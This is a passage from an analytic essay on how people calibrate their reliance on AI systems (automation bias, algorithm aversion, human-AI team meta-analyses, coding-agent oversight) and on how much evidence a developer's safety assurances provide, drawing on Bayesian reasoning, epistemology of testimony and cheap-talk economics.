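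The measures also require people to make a first decision without the AI, which Schoeffer and colleagues point out does not happen in many real settings. On a ward, the alert may arrive before the doctor has thought about the patient. During a trial, a hospital could ask doctors to record their own judgment first, but they may then be reluctant to change it.

### The wrong rate or the wrong cases

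The doctor in the example made 15 fewer correct decisions than perfect reliance would have produced. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate how many of these were lost because the doctor followed the AI system too often or too rarely, and how many because the doctor followed it in the wrong cases.

A person's reliance level can be defined as the share of their disagreements with an AI system in which they follow the system. In one example, a doctor and an AI system disagreed in 45 cases. The doctor followed the system in 27 of them, 21 times rightly and 6 times wrongly, so the reliance level was 60%. Someone who always chose correctly would have followed it in 30 cases, or 67%, so the doctor followed it slightly too rarely.

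Guo and colleagues then compare the doctor's result with three others:

| Result | How someone would get it | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow whichever is better on average, here the AI system | 75 |
| Benchmark | Choose as well as possible in every disagreement | 90 |
| Benchmark at the doctor's rate | Follow the system in 27 disagreements, but choose the best 27 | 87 |
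| Actual result | Follow the system in the doctor's 27 | 75 |

A perfect chooser who could follow the AI in only 27 disagreements would get all 27 right, along with the 15 cases where only the doctor was right. Adding the 45 that both got right makes 87. The drop from 90 to 87 is the reliance loss, caused by following the AI at the wrong rate. The drop from 87 to 75 is the discrimination loss, caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 15, so the reliance loss is 20% of the possible gain and the discrimination loss is 80%.

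The doctor had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Someone who followed the system in 27 disagreements chosen at random would get 69 decisions right on average, six fewer than the doctor. But the doctor still only matched what the system would have achieved alone.

The two losses need different remedies. Someone who follows a system too often or too rarely may only need to know how accurate it is, but someone who follows it in the wrong cases needs to know where it fails, and general advice to trust AI more or less will do little good. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI system's help, and found that most of the loss came from accepting the system's advice on the wrong questions. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made people rely on the system too much. People did follow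 it more often than was ideal, but this caused little of the loss.

The benchmark of 90 is high because it assumes someone could tell who was right in every disagreement. Suppose the only useful clue is whether the patient has had a transplant. Of the 45 disagreements, 12 concern transplant patients, and the doctor is right in 10 of those. The AI system is right in 28 of the other 33. The best policy is to follow the doctor for transplant patients and the system for everyone else, which gives 83 correct decisions. At the doctor's actual rate of reliance, the best possible result would be about 79. The reliance loss and the discrimination loss are now about four decisions each, so the wrong rate of reliance accounts for roughly half of the shortfall instead of a fifth.

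The diagnosis therefore depends on what the doctor could have known. Guo and colleagues used the generous benchmark in their main reanalyses, but they report that a more cautious version, which groups similar cases, supported the same conclusions.

Guo and colleagues' approach also avoids judging people by luck. A doctor who follows advice that is right for 95% of similar patients has made a good decision even if the advice is wrong this time. Counting correct and incorrect answers would classify that decision as overreliance, whereas their approach compares the results the doctor could have expected from each choice. It can also give a missed sepsis case more weight than an unnecessary test, which the 100-case example does not do.

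The method is harder to apply to chatbots because it assumes that people choose between their own answer and the system's. A doctor may keep half of a chatbot's treatment plan, change a dose and add a test. The doctor has then neither followed nor rejected the plan as a whole, so a researcher would have to break it into separate decisions before measuring either loss.

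## How well do people calibrate their reliance in practice?

People who work with an AI system usually do better than they would without it, but on average they do worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Experiments since the 1990s suggest several reasons. People miss problems that a machine does not flag, and follow its instructions even when better evidence contradicts them. They also stop using good machines after seeing them make mistakes.

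### The operator who watches a machine

Engineers often automate a process because a machine can run it better than a person, and then employ a person to check that the machine is running it properly. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) called this monitoring an impossible task. The machine takes more factors into account than the operator can, and works faster, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

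Attention is another problem. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Some managers make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

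Operators also lose the skills they would need to take over, which they usually have to do when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than normal. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that later operators would lack that experience. Hospitals could have the same problem with sepsis risk scores. Doctors who trained before the scores existed learned to recognise sepsis unaided, but doctors who have always had a score may be worse at spotting the patients it misses.

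### Automation bias

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how often monitoring fails, which Bainbridge had not done. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights, during which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges never were. The aid failed to announce six of the events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted.

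Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its false instructions, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six. Psychologists call missing an event because the aid did not announce it an omission error, and following a false instruction a commission error. Both are forms of automation bias.

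The aid still improved performance overall. Students who used it responded correctly to an average of 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about 6 fewer right on the 12 that it got wrong. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the benefit would have disappeared once the aid failed on about a fifth of events.

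The students made these mistakes even though they underestimated the aid's reliability. On average they put it at about 82%, but the aid was 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in saying what to do. Telling them the true figure would have corrected their belief but might have led them to follow the aid even more.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today (2000) reported that on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they had been reminded beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. People's accounts of how they check a machine can therefore be a poor guide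 to what they do.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions from an AI system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

### Aversion and appreciation

People sometimes trust machines too little, so making them more sceptical is not always the remedy. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found people rejecting a statistical model that predicted better than they did. In the first of five studies, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. Before the main task, some watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

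Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by choosing the model, against $1.38 by using their own predictions. But those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even when they had just seen it outperform them. The published statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 in this study between seeing both the model's results and one's own and rejecting the model. The correlation was between 0.12 and 0.23 in the three other studies that made the comparison, two of which used a task in which people made almost twice as much error as the model.

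Seeing a model's results sometimes makes people only modestly less likely to choose it. In the largest study, people ranked American states by airline traffic. Some thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right. Of these people, 63% chose the model if they had not seen its results, and 55% chose it if they had.

Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. People who had seen no results expected it to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got six. But they also expected to get about 17 right themselves, when people actually got about two. People went wrong by holding the model's errors against it while overlooking their own larger errors. Seeing their own results did not significantly reduce how often they chose their own estimates over the model's.

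Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, read an estimate of 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it came from people. Logg and colleagues measured what share of the distance to the advice each person moved, so someone who went from 183 pounds to 173 would score 50%. The average was 45% for advice labelled as an algorithm's and 30% for the same advice labelled as other people's, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. They found similar differences when people predicted the popularity of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. When they asked 119 researchers to predict the results for attraction, the average researcher expected people to prefer human advice.

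Both findings can hold because the people in Logg's experiments had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, while those who avoided the model in Dietvorst's studies had. Dietvorst's participants who had not yet seen any results either preferred the model or were indifferent. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with people who had not seen any results, 66% chose the algorithm over their own judgment.

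Reliance on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In the same experiment, 88% of participants chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore a preference for one's own judgment.

People can also value an algorithm's advice and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues offered advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. They calculated that people should have moved halfway towards the single person's estimate and all the way to the algorithm's. On average, people moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's. The experts tested, 70 American national security professionals, gave less weight to any advice than members of the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate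 when the advice came from an algorithm.

Hospital staff can spot some of a machine's errors much more easily than others. A nurse who answers a false sepsis alert soon discovers the mistake, but if the system misses a patient with sepsis, the nurse may not find out until much later. Staff could therefore lose faith in the alerts and still assume that a patient without one is fine.

### Whether people and AI do better together

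Two large analyses compare people using AI with people alone and with AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of experiments that measured all three. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates that work for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

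| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 better (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse (0.07 to 0.39) | 0.35 worse (0.18 to 0.52) |

AI agents found the studies for the 2026 analysis and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the analysis probably contains some errors. But it found the same pattern as the 2024 analysis using almost entirely different studies. Only 171 of its 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI system alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not whether people using AI did better than the AI alone.

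The 2024 analysis found that the outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI system did, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that one research team studied using the same design and the same AI accuracy. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI system 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI system 73%, but together they reached only 69%.

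Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule an AI system. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the system's answers to reject. This would be an example of the discrimination loss described earlier, in which people follow advice in the wrong cases.

The type of task also seems to matter. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between fixed options. They did slightly better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, but that gain was based on only 34 results and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

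These results weaken a common assurance that a system is safe because a person reviews its output. If the system is better at the task than the reviewer, the review may make the output worse on average. But average performance gives no special weight to the most harmful mistakes, so a reviewer who catches those may still be useful despite introducing smaller ones. A developer that makes this argument should be able to show that its reviewers catch the most harmful mistakes.

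### Chatbots and coding agents

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and the explanations can make people more confident than they should be. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The study compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and their estimates were a poorer guide to which answers were right than the model's internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate.

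People may also misjudge whether AI is helping them, even in work they know well. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks in software projects they had contributed to for years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

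METR updated this result in February 2026, after repeating the experiment with newer tools. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the new figures unreliable, and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many developers would no longer agree to do certain tasks without AI. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools. The developers' misjudgment in that trial is harder to dismiss, because they had just done the work and were still wrong about whether AI had saved them time.

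Users of coding agents check less of the work in advance as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users.

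Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That would be a sensible way to use a reliable agent, and the rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users have not simply stopped paying attention. But the figures do not measure whether they interrupted at the right moments. Bainbridge thought people could not watch for occasional trouble well for long, and Anthropic has an interest in customers being comfortable approving fewer actions.

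### What helps, and what it costs

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024. In 2026 they found that people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations, but this result was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. People could also gain more over working alone without getting better at rejecting bad advice. In one experiment described in the previous section, explanations made people follow both right and wrong advice more often, by about the same amount. Explanations are easy to produce but take time to read, and Steyvers's results suggest that longer ones can do harm.

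**Displays of confidence** also had no significant effect in the 2024 analysis. Steyvers and colleagues had more success when they reworded a model's explanations to express more or less doubt, depending on its internal confidence. People then estimated the model's accuracy more closely and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This takes almost no effort from the reader, but the developer has to measure the model's confidence and present it honestly. A statement that the model is 90% sure is another assurance that users cannot verify from a single answer.

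Making users answer before they see the AI's advice forces them to think first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar interruptions with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The interruptions reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations but did not eliminate it, and people liked the most effective designs least. Answering first can also take a lot of time. If it takes two minutes per patient, a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would spend about 670 hours on it annually.

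Having people answer before they see the advice may replace overreliance with underreliance. The people in Logg's weight-guessing experiments all answered first, and then relied too little on good advice. A hospital worried about staff following a poor score might accept that risk, but it would be a mistake if the score were more accurate than the staff.

Training people and adding a second person have had limited success against automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared pairs with people working alone, and varied the instructions participants received. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors, where people follow a false instruction from the system, but not omission errors, where they miss a problem the system didn't flag. Pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. These results are plausible because people can check a false instruction, but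 to catch an omission they have to keep looking when nothing has prompted them to, and two people may each assume the other is doing it.

**Letting people adjust the output** addresses underreliance. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. But some of their changes will make good forecasts worse, so a designer has to limit the changes enough to keep most of the algorithm's advantage.

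**Dividing the work** means giving each part of a task to the person or the AI system, whichever does it better, so the person does not have to second-guess every answer. In the 2026 analysis, this was associated with better results compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the system did better alone. The finding is again exploratory, and the 2024 analysis found only three experiments that had tried this approach. It may be the most promising of these remedies for a hospital, but someone first has to find out which parts the system does better, which requires testing that many users cannot do.

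### What users cannot learn from using a system

These remedies help people make better use of the evidence they have, but users never see some of the evidence that matters. Suppose a chatbot gives one dangerous answer in every 10,000. Someone who asks it 1,000 questions a year has about a 90% chance of seeing none that year, and could reasonably conclude that it is safe. If the chatbot answers 10 million questions a day, it gives about 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The company might be able to find a pattern in those answers that no single user could.

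Ordinary use also reveals little about safeguards or the company's conduct. If a company removed a chatbot's weapons filter overnight, people who never ask about weapons would notice no difference. Making users answer a question before they see the model's answer, or showing them the model's confidence, would not help, because neither gives them information about what the company did.

The students in Skitka's experiment made many mistakes even though they could check the aid against gauges they knew to be accurate. Most users of AI lack that advantage when they judge rare failures, safeguards and company conduct, because they usually have only the developer's own account.

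## How much evidence is a developer's assurance?

A developer's statement that its system is safe is what philosophers call testimony, one person telling another that something is so. Its strength as evidence depends less on the developer's honesty than on whether the developer would have said the same thing about an unsafe system.

### Believing what others say

Hume argues in *Of Miracles* that people believe testimony because they have found that reports usually match the facts. Trust should therefore vary with the circumstances. His grounds for suspicion include witnesses who contradict each other and witnesses who "have an interest in what they affirm", as a vendor does when it describes its own sepsis score.

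Thomas Reid, another Scottish philosopher of the time, thought that people are born with a disposition to believe what others tell them. In a 1764 passage quoted in *T. Reid's argument*, he reasons that if this disposition came from reasoning and experience, it would grow as they do, but small children, who have the least of both, believe almost anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes problems with both views. Hume's followers say that listeners need positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons cannot ultimately rest on more testimony. Few people have time to check enough history or medicine themselves to meet that standard, and a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems entitled to believe the answer without such reasons. Reid's followers say that listeners need only lack reasons for doubt,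 which would seem to justify believing an anonymous blogger. Jennifer Lackey takes a middle position, in which the speaker must actually be reliable and the listener needs just enough reason that believing the speaker is not irrational.

The dispute matters less for developers because, even on Reid's view, evidence about the speaker can override the default. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines someone resting in a parked car with their eyes closed while a person nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener may be justified in believing the descriptions until they open their eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A hospital is in the same position when it learns that its vendor never tested the sepsis score on any patients. A financial interest is also a reason for doubt, though a much weaker one.

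Some philosophers think an assurance gives the listener something other than evidence. On their "assurance view", a speaker guarantees the truth of a statement to the listener, and the guarantee helps to justify the listener's belief. Lackey objects that an eavesdropper who knows just as much about the speaker has equally good reason to believe the statement, although the speaker guaranteed nothing to the eavesdropper. The objection seems right for vendors. A journalist who reads a vendor's contract learns as much about the sepsis score as the hospital that signed it. The hospital also has the right to sue, but that right is evidence for both of them, because it makes a false statement more expensive for the vendor.

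### An assurance in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to calculate what an assurance is worth. It is simplest in terms of odds, which here are the probability that a system is safe divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the system is safe, divided by the probability of seeing it if the system is unsafe. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and does not change the probability that the system is safe.

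Suppose a hospital thinks there is an 80% chance that a system is safe, so the odds are 4 to 1. Suppose also that developers of safe systems give an assurance 98% of the time, and developers of unsafe systems give one 90% of the time. The assurance then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09, which raises the odds to about 4.36 to 1 and the probability to about 81%. The table compares the assurance with a test that 95% of safe systems pass, as do 20% of unsafe ones. All the figures are invented.

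| Evidence | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Chance of safety, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer gives an assurance | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 81% |
| The developer gives none | 2% | 10% | 0.20 | 44% |
| The system passes the test | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 95% |
| The system fails the test | 5% | 80% | 0.06 | 20% |

In this example, 81% of the assurances are true, but 80% of the systems were safe to begin with, so an assurance adds almost no evidence. About 18 such assurances, each from a separate source with its own evidence, would be needed to match one passed test.

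The result depends mostly on how often developers of unsafe systems say that their systems are safe. If they did so 50% of the time instead of 90%, the assurance would raise the probability of safety to 89%. At 10%, the probability would rise to almost 98%, and the developer's word would be better evidence than the test. People who argue about whether to take a company's word are often disagreeing about that rate of false assurance, which nobody has measured well.

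The starting probability matters too. Hume argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous. The same reasoning applies to less dramatic claims. If a vendor says its sepsis score never misses a case, a hospital might start by giving that claim a 2% chance of being true. Even a passed test with a likelihood ratio of 4.75 would raise that chance to only about 9%, and the vendor's assurance alone would barely raise it.

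### When the hospital repeats the vendor's claim

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when a second person's testimony adds evidence to the first's. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but hearing from a thousand of them provides no more evidence than hearing from the guru alone.

To combine a vendor's claim with a hospital's, a patient should multiply the vendor's likelihood ratio by a second ratio. This is the probability that the hospital repeats the vendor's claim if the system is safe, divided by the probability that it does so if the system is unsafe. If the hospital repeats every claim the vendor makes, both probabilities are 100% and the second ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 if the hospital repeats only 40% of vendors' claims but chooses them regardless of whether they are true. Goldman calls such a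 source a "non-discriminating reflector".

The hospital's endorsement adds evidence if the hospital might have caught an error. Suppose it runs a small trial and would then endorse 95% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones. The second ratio is then 1.58 (95/60), and the patient's confidence rises from 81% to 87%. The hospital does not need to assess the system from scratch, since on Goldman's account someone who listens to another person's reasons and looks hard for objections also adds evidence.

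Double counting does more harm when the original claim provides some evidence. If the vendor's assurance has a likelihood ratio of 3, it should raise a patient's confidence from 80% to 92%. A patient who treats the vendor, the hospital and the doctor as three independent sources will multiply the odds by 27 and become 99% sure.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent sources is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. A hospital can add evidence without testing the product. If it buys only from vendors whose earlier products worked well, its endorsement gives a patient new information about the vendor. But such a hospital is more likely to repeat true claims than false ones, so the second ratio is above 1 and the formula already accounts for this evidence. Under the formula, the endorsement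 adds nothing if the hospital chose the score because it came with the records system.

Agreement between developers raises the same problem. Goldman warns that a whole field can share a bias, for instance because everyone in it gains from exaggerating the strength of the evidence. If five AI companies say that a kind of testing is enough, and all five would have to delay products if it were not, their agreement is much weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be.

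### Choosing between a developer and its critics

Goldman mainly asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree, such as a vendor's chief scientist and an academic critic. He suggests five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A patient who cannot follow the arguments can still notice that the critic has answered each of the vendor's points but the vendor has not answered the critic's. Goldman thinks this is some sign that the critic has greater expertise. He puts less weight on quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give those too.

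Outsiders can often find out about interests more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and others, which compared published reports on new cancer drugs. Among reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. As a rough calculation, suppose that both groups studied equally good drugs, that 38% of the drugs really were poor, and that the companies' few unfavourable reports were all about poor drugs. Company-sponsored reports would then have had no unfavourable conclusion for 33 of every 38 poor drugs and for every good one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.15. A company-sponsored report without an unfavourable conclusion would therefore raise a reader's confidence in a drug from 62% to 65%. The reports may have been more informative than that, because companies may prefer to sponsor studies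 of drugs they already expect to work.

Goldman suspects that track records may be the best of the five, although laypeople seem unable to judge whether an expert's past answers were right. He answers that some claims become easier to check with time. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Similarly, a hospital manager may be unable to judge a vendor's forecast that a score will catch 80% of sepsis cases, but can compare the forecast with the hospital's own count a year later.

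A record of mostly true assurances is not enough, though, because developers can build one by nearly always claiming that their systems are safe. In the example above, developers who did this were right 81% of the time. A more useful record would include times when the developer reported bad news.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and doubts that this approach reliably leads laypeople to better justified judgments. The five tests do seem too weak to settle a close dispute between a vendor and a serious critic. They are more useful for deciding how much to trust a vendor's claim when nobody has contradicted it.

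### Cheap talk

Economists have studied how much a listener can learn from a speaker who wants to influence them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose message reaches a receiver before the receiver makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender faces no penalty for lying and the receiver cannot verify what the message says.

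To apply a version of the model to the hospital, suppose that a sepsis score's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that only the vendor knows it. The hospital wants its reliance on the score to match the quality, so a score of quality 60 should get a reliance of 60. The vendor wants the reliance to be 10 points higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the hospital's actual reliance and the reliance that side wants.

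The vendor cannot credibly state an exact figure. If the hospital believed the vendor's figures, a vendor whose score had a quality of 60 would claim 70. If the hospital learned to subtract 10, the vendor would claim 80.

But the vendor can credibly say whether its score is above or below 30. The hospital will respond with the midpoint of the range, a reliance of 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". A vendor whose score is exactly 30 wants a reliance of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the two answers. Vendors with higher scores do better by saying "above", and those with lower scores do better by saying "below", so all of them tell the truth. If vendors wanted 25 points more reliance than their scores deserved, even this report would not be credible, because those just below any dividing line would claim to be above it.

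Sobel and Crawford prove that in such situations the sender always reveals only a range. They also show that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but if one side's gain is the other's loss, the message conveys no information.

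A vendor's and a hospital's interests partly agree, because neither wants patients to die and both want to avoid a lawsuit. How far they agree depends on the statement. A hospital has more reason to believe the vendor when it warns that the score should be switched off after a fault than when it claims that the new version is worth paying for.

Senders usually have some reason not to lie, such as random audits, the work of falsifying figures or a dislike of lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds these deterrents to the model. Kartik finds that senders still exaggerate almost all the time, but that receivers expect it and adjust. A vendor that reports its score's true quality is therefore at a disadvantage, because hospitals assume that the real figure is lower. As the deterrents get stronger, senders exaggerate less and their messages become more informative.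 But the best senders always bunch together at the top of the scale, where there is no room left to exaggerate. If every vendor describes its safety testing as "rigorous", a hospital cannot use the word to tell which vendor's testing is rigorous.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied the opposite case, in which a seller can withhold information but cannot lie, because buyers can verify whatever the seller shows them. Suppose five vendors have found that their scores catch 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of sepsis cases. If none of them publishes, hospitals will assume that each score catches the average, 70%. The two best vendors gain by publishing, which lowers the average among the silent ones to 60%. The vendor at 70% now gains by publishing too, and then the vendor at 60%. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only the worst vendor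 silent, and hospitals can infer its result.

In the earlier example, a missing assurance also lowered the probability of safety, from 80% to 44%. The drop was that large only because nearly all developers gave an assurance. Suppose instead that half of all developers have no test results and say nothing, whether their systems are safe or not, while the other half behave as before. Silence then lowers the probability of safety only to 79%, because a silent developer has probably just not tested its system.

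The result also fails for other reasons. If tests are expensive to run or publish, a vendor with a good product may not bother. Some buyers do not notice that information is missing. A developer may also have a good reason for silence, such as protecting its safeguards, but developers with something to hide can give the same reason.

Unravelling also works best when quality is a single number that every buyer wants to be high, and AI safety has no such number. A developer can publish results on the dozen measures where its system does well, and customers who don't know about other measures won't notice what was left out. A developer that expects a bad result can also skip the test, and then truthfully say that it knows of no problem.

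### What gives an assurance weight

An assurance is strong evidence if a developer with an unsafe system would be unlikely to give it. It therefore carries more weight when giving it would have worse consequences for that developer than for one with a safe system.

Liability can make a developer's assurance stronger evidence of safety. Suppose a vendor would make $500,000 in profit from selling a hospital its sepsis score, and offers to pay the hospital $2 million if the score catches fewer than 70% of cases in the first year. A vendor that thinks it has a 2% chance of paying expects the guarantee to cost $40,000 and will sign, while one that thinks the chance is 60% expects it to cost $1.2 million and will refuse. If guarantees reduced the share of unsafe developers giving assurances from 90% to 30%, an assurance would raise the probability of safety from 80% to 93%.

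Such a guarantee is worth little if nobody will count the missed cases, or if the harm could exceed what the company can pay. A small firm whose product could cause billions of dollars in damage risks only its own assets. A vendor that wrongly believes its score is good will also sign readily.

Other commitments can also be evidence of safety if they would hurt the developer of an unsafe system more than the developer of a safe one. For example, a developer might let customers cancel without penalty if an outside test goes badly, or promise to publish a study's result before knowing what it is. An expensive safety brochure is poor evidence because it costs a careful company and a careless one about the same.

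Detail makes an assurance stronger evidence when someone could check it. Hume thought witnesses deserved full confidence only if, among other conditions, they had a reputation to lose and described events so public that any falsehood would be exposed. "Our score is highly accurate" meets neither condition. "Our score caught 322 of 400 sepsis cases at these three hospitals last year" identifies hospitals whose staff could contradict it. A hospital can give this second claim some credit without calling them, provided the vendor expected someone to call.

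### Lies, mistakes and omissions

A developer may give a false assurance by lying, making an honest error or reporting selectively. In an honest error, the developer believes what it says but has tested badly or misread the results. In selective reporting, everything the developer says may be true, but it leaves out results that would change the listener's mind.

Suppose that 90 out of 100 developers with unsafe systems give an assurance. Of these, 60 are honestly mistaken, 25 have left out bad results and 5 are lying. If a new law stopped all the lying and changed nothing else, an assurance would raise the probability of safety from 80% to 82%, barely more than it did before the law. If better testing instead corrected all the honest errors, and those developers then gave no assurance, an assurance would raise the probability to 93%. The split is invented, but it shows that an industry of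 honest people can still give assurances that provide almost no evidence of safety.

Selective reporting can greatly weaken even good evidence. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a salesman with a chart on which one furnace has a lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer does not know how many other charts the salesman could have shown. Similarly, a developer might run ten independent tests like the earlier one, which 20% of unsafe systems pass, and truthfully report only one pass. An unsafe system has about an 89% chance of passing at least one of the ten. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 4.75 to 1.12, and the reported pass raises the probability of safety to 82% instead of 95%.

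Lies, sincere mistakes and selective reporting need different remedies. Penalties deter lies but do little about sincere mistakes, which are more likely to come to light if someone else repeats the test. Repeating only the test the developer reported may not expose selective reporting, because the system might pass it again. A developer can rule out selective reporting by announcing its tests before running them and then publishing every result.

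### A conflict of interest does not make a claim false

Developers can fairly object that a statement is not false just because someone profits from making it. In terms of Bayes' rule, a conflict of interest makes a developer more likely to give an assurance when its system is unsafe, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. At 1, the assurance should leave the listener's belief unchanged. Someone who thought a system had an 80% chance of being safe would be wrong to decide it was unsafe because the company praised it. Similarly, the drug companies' favourable reports were weak evidence for the drugs, not evidence against them.

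A developer's critics may also have compromising interests, such as selling a rival product or building a reputation for exposing companies. Goldman notes that this is often true of both experts in a dispute, and that only a real difference between their interests matters.

Developers also point out, correctly, that they usually know more about their systems than anyone else, but a listener learns only what they choose to say. In the first example, the likelihood ratio would still have been 1.09 even if every developer of an unsafe system had known it was unsafe, because 90% of them gave the assurance anyway. Knowing which tests its system would fail can even help a developer mislead.

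A developer's statements are most useful to others when they go against its own interest. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that a vendor's score has a certain fault. Suppose also that 30% of vendors whose scores have the fault admit it, and 0.5% of the others report it by mistake. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 60 and raises the probability of the fault to 94%. A denial from the same vendor would be very weak evidence. But some apparent admissions serve the developer's interest. A company that warns that its new model is dangerously good at hacking is also advertising the model's capability.

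### Showing the reasons

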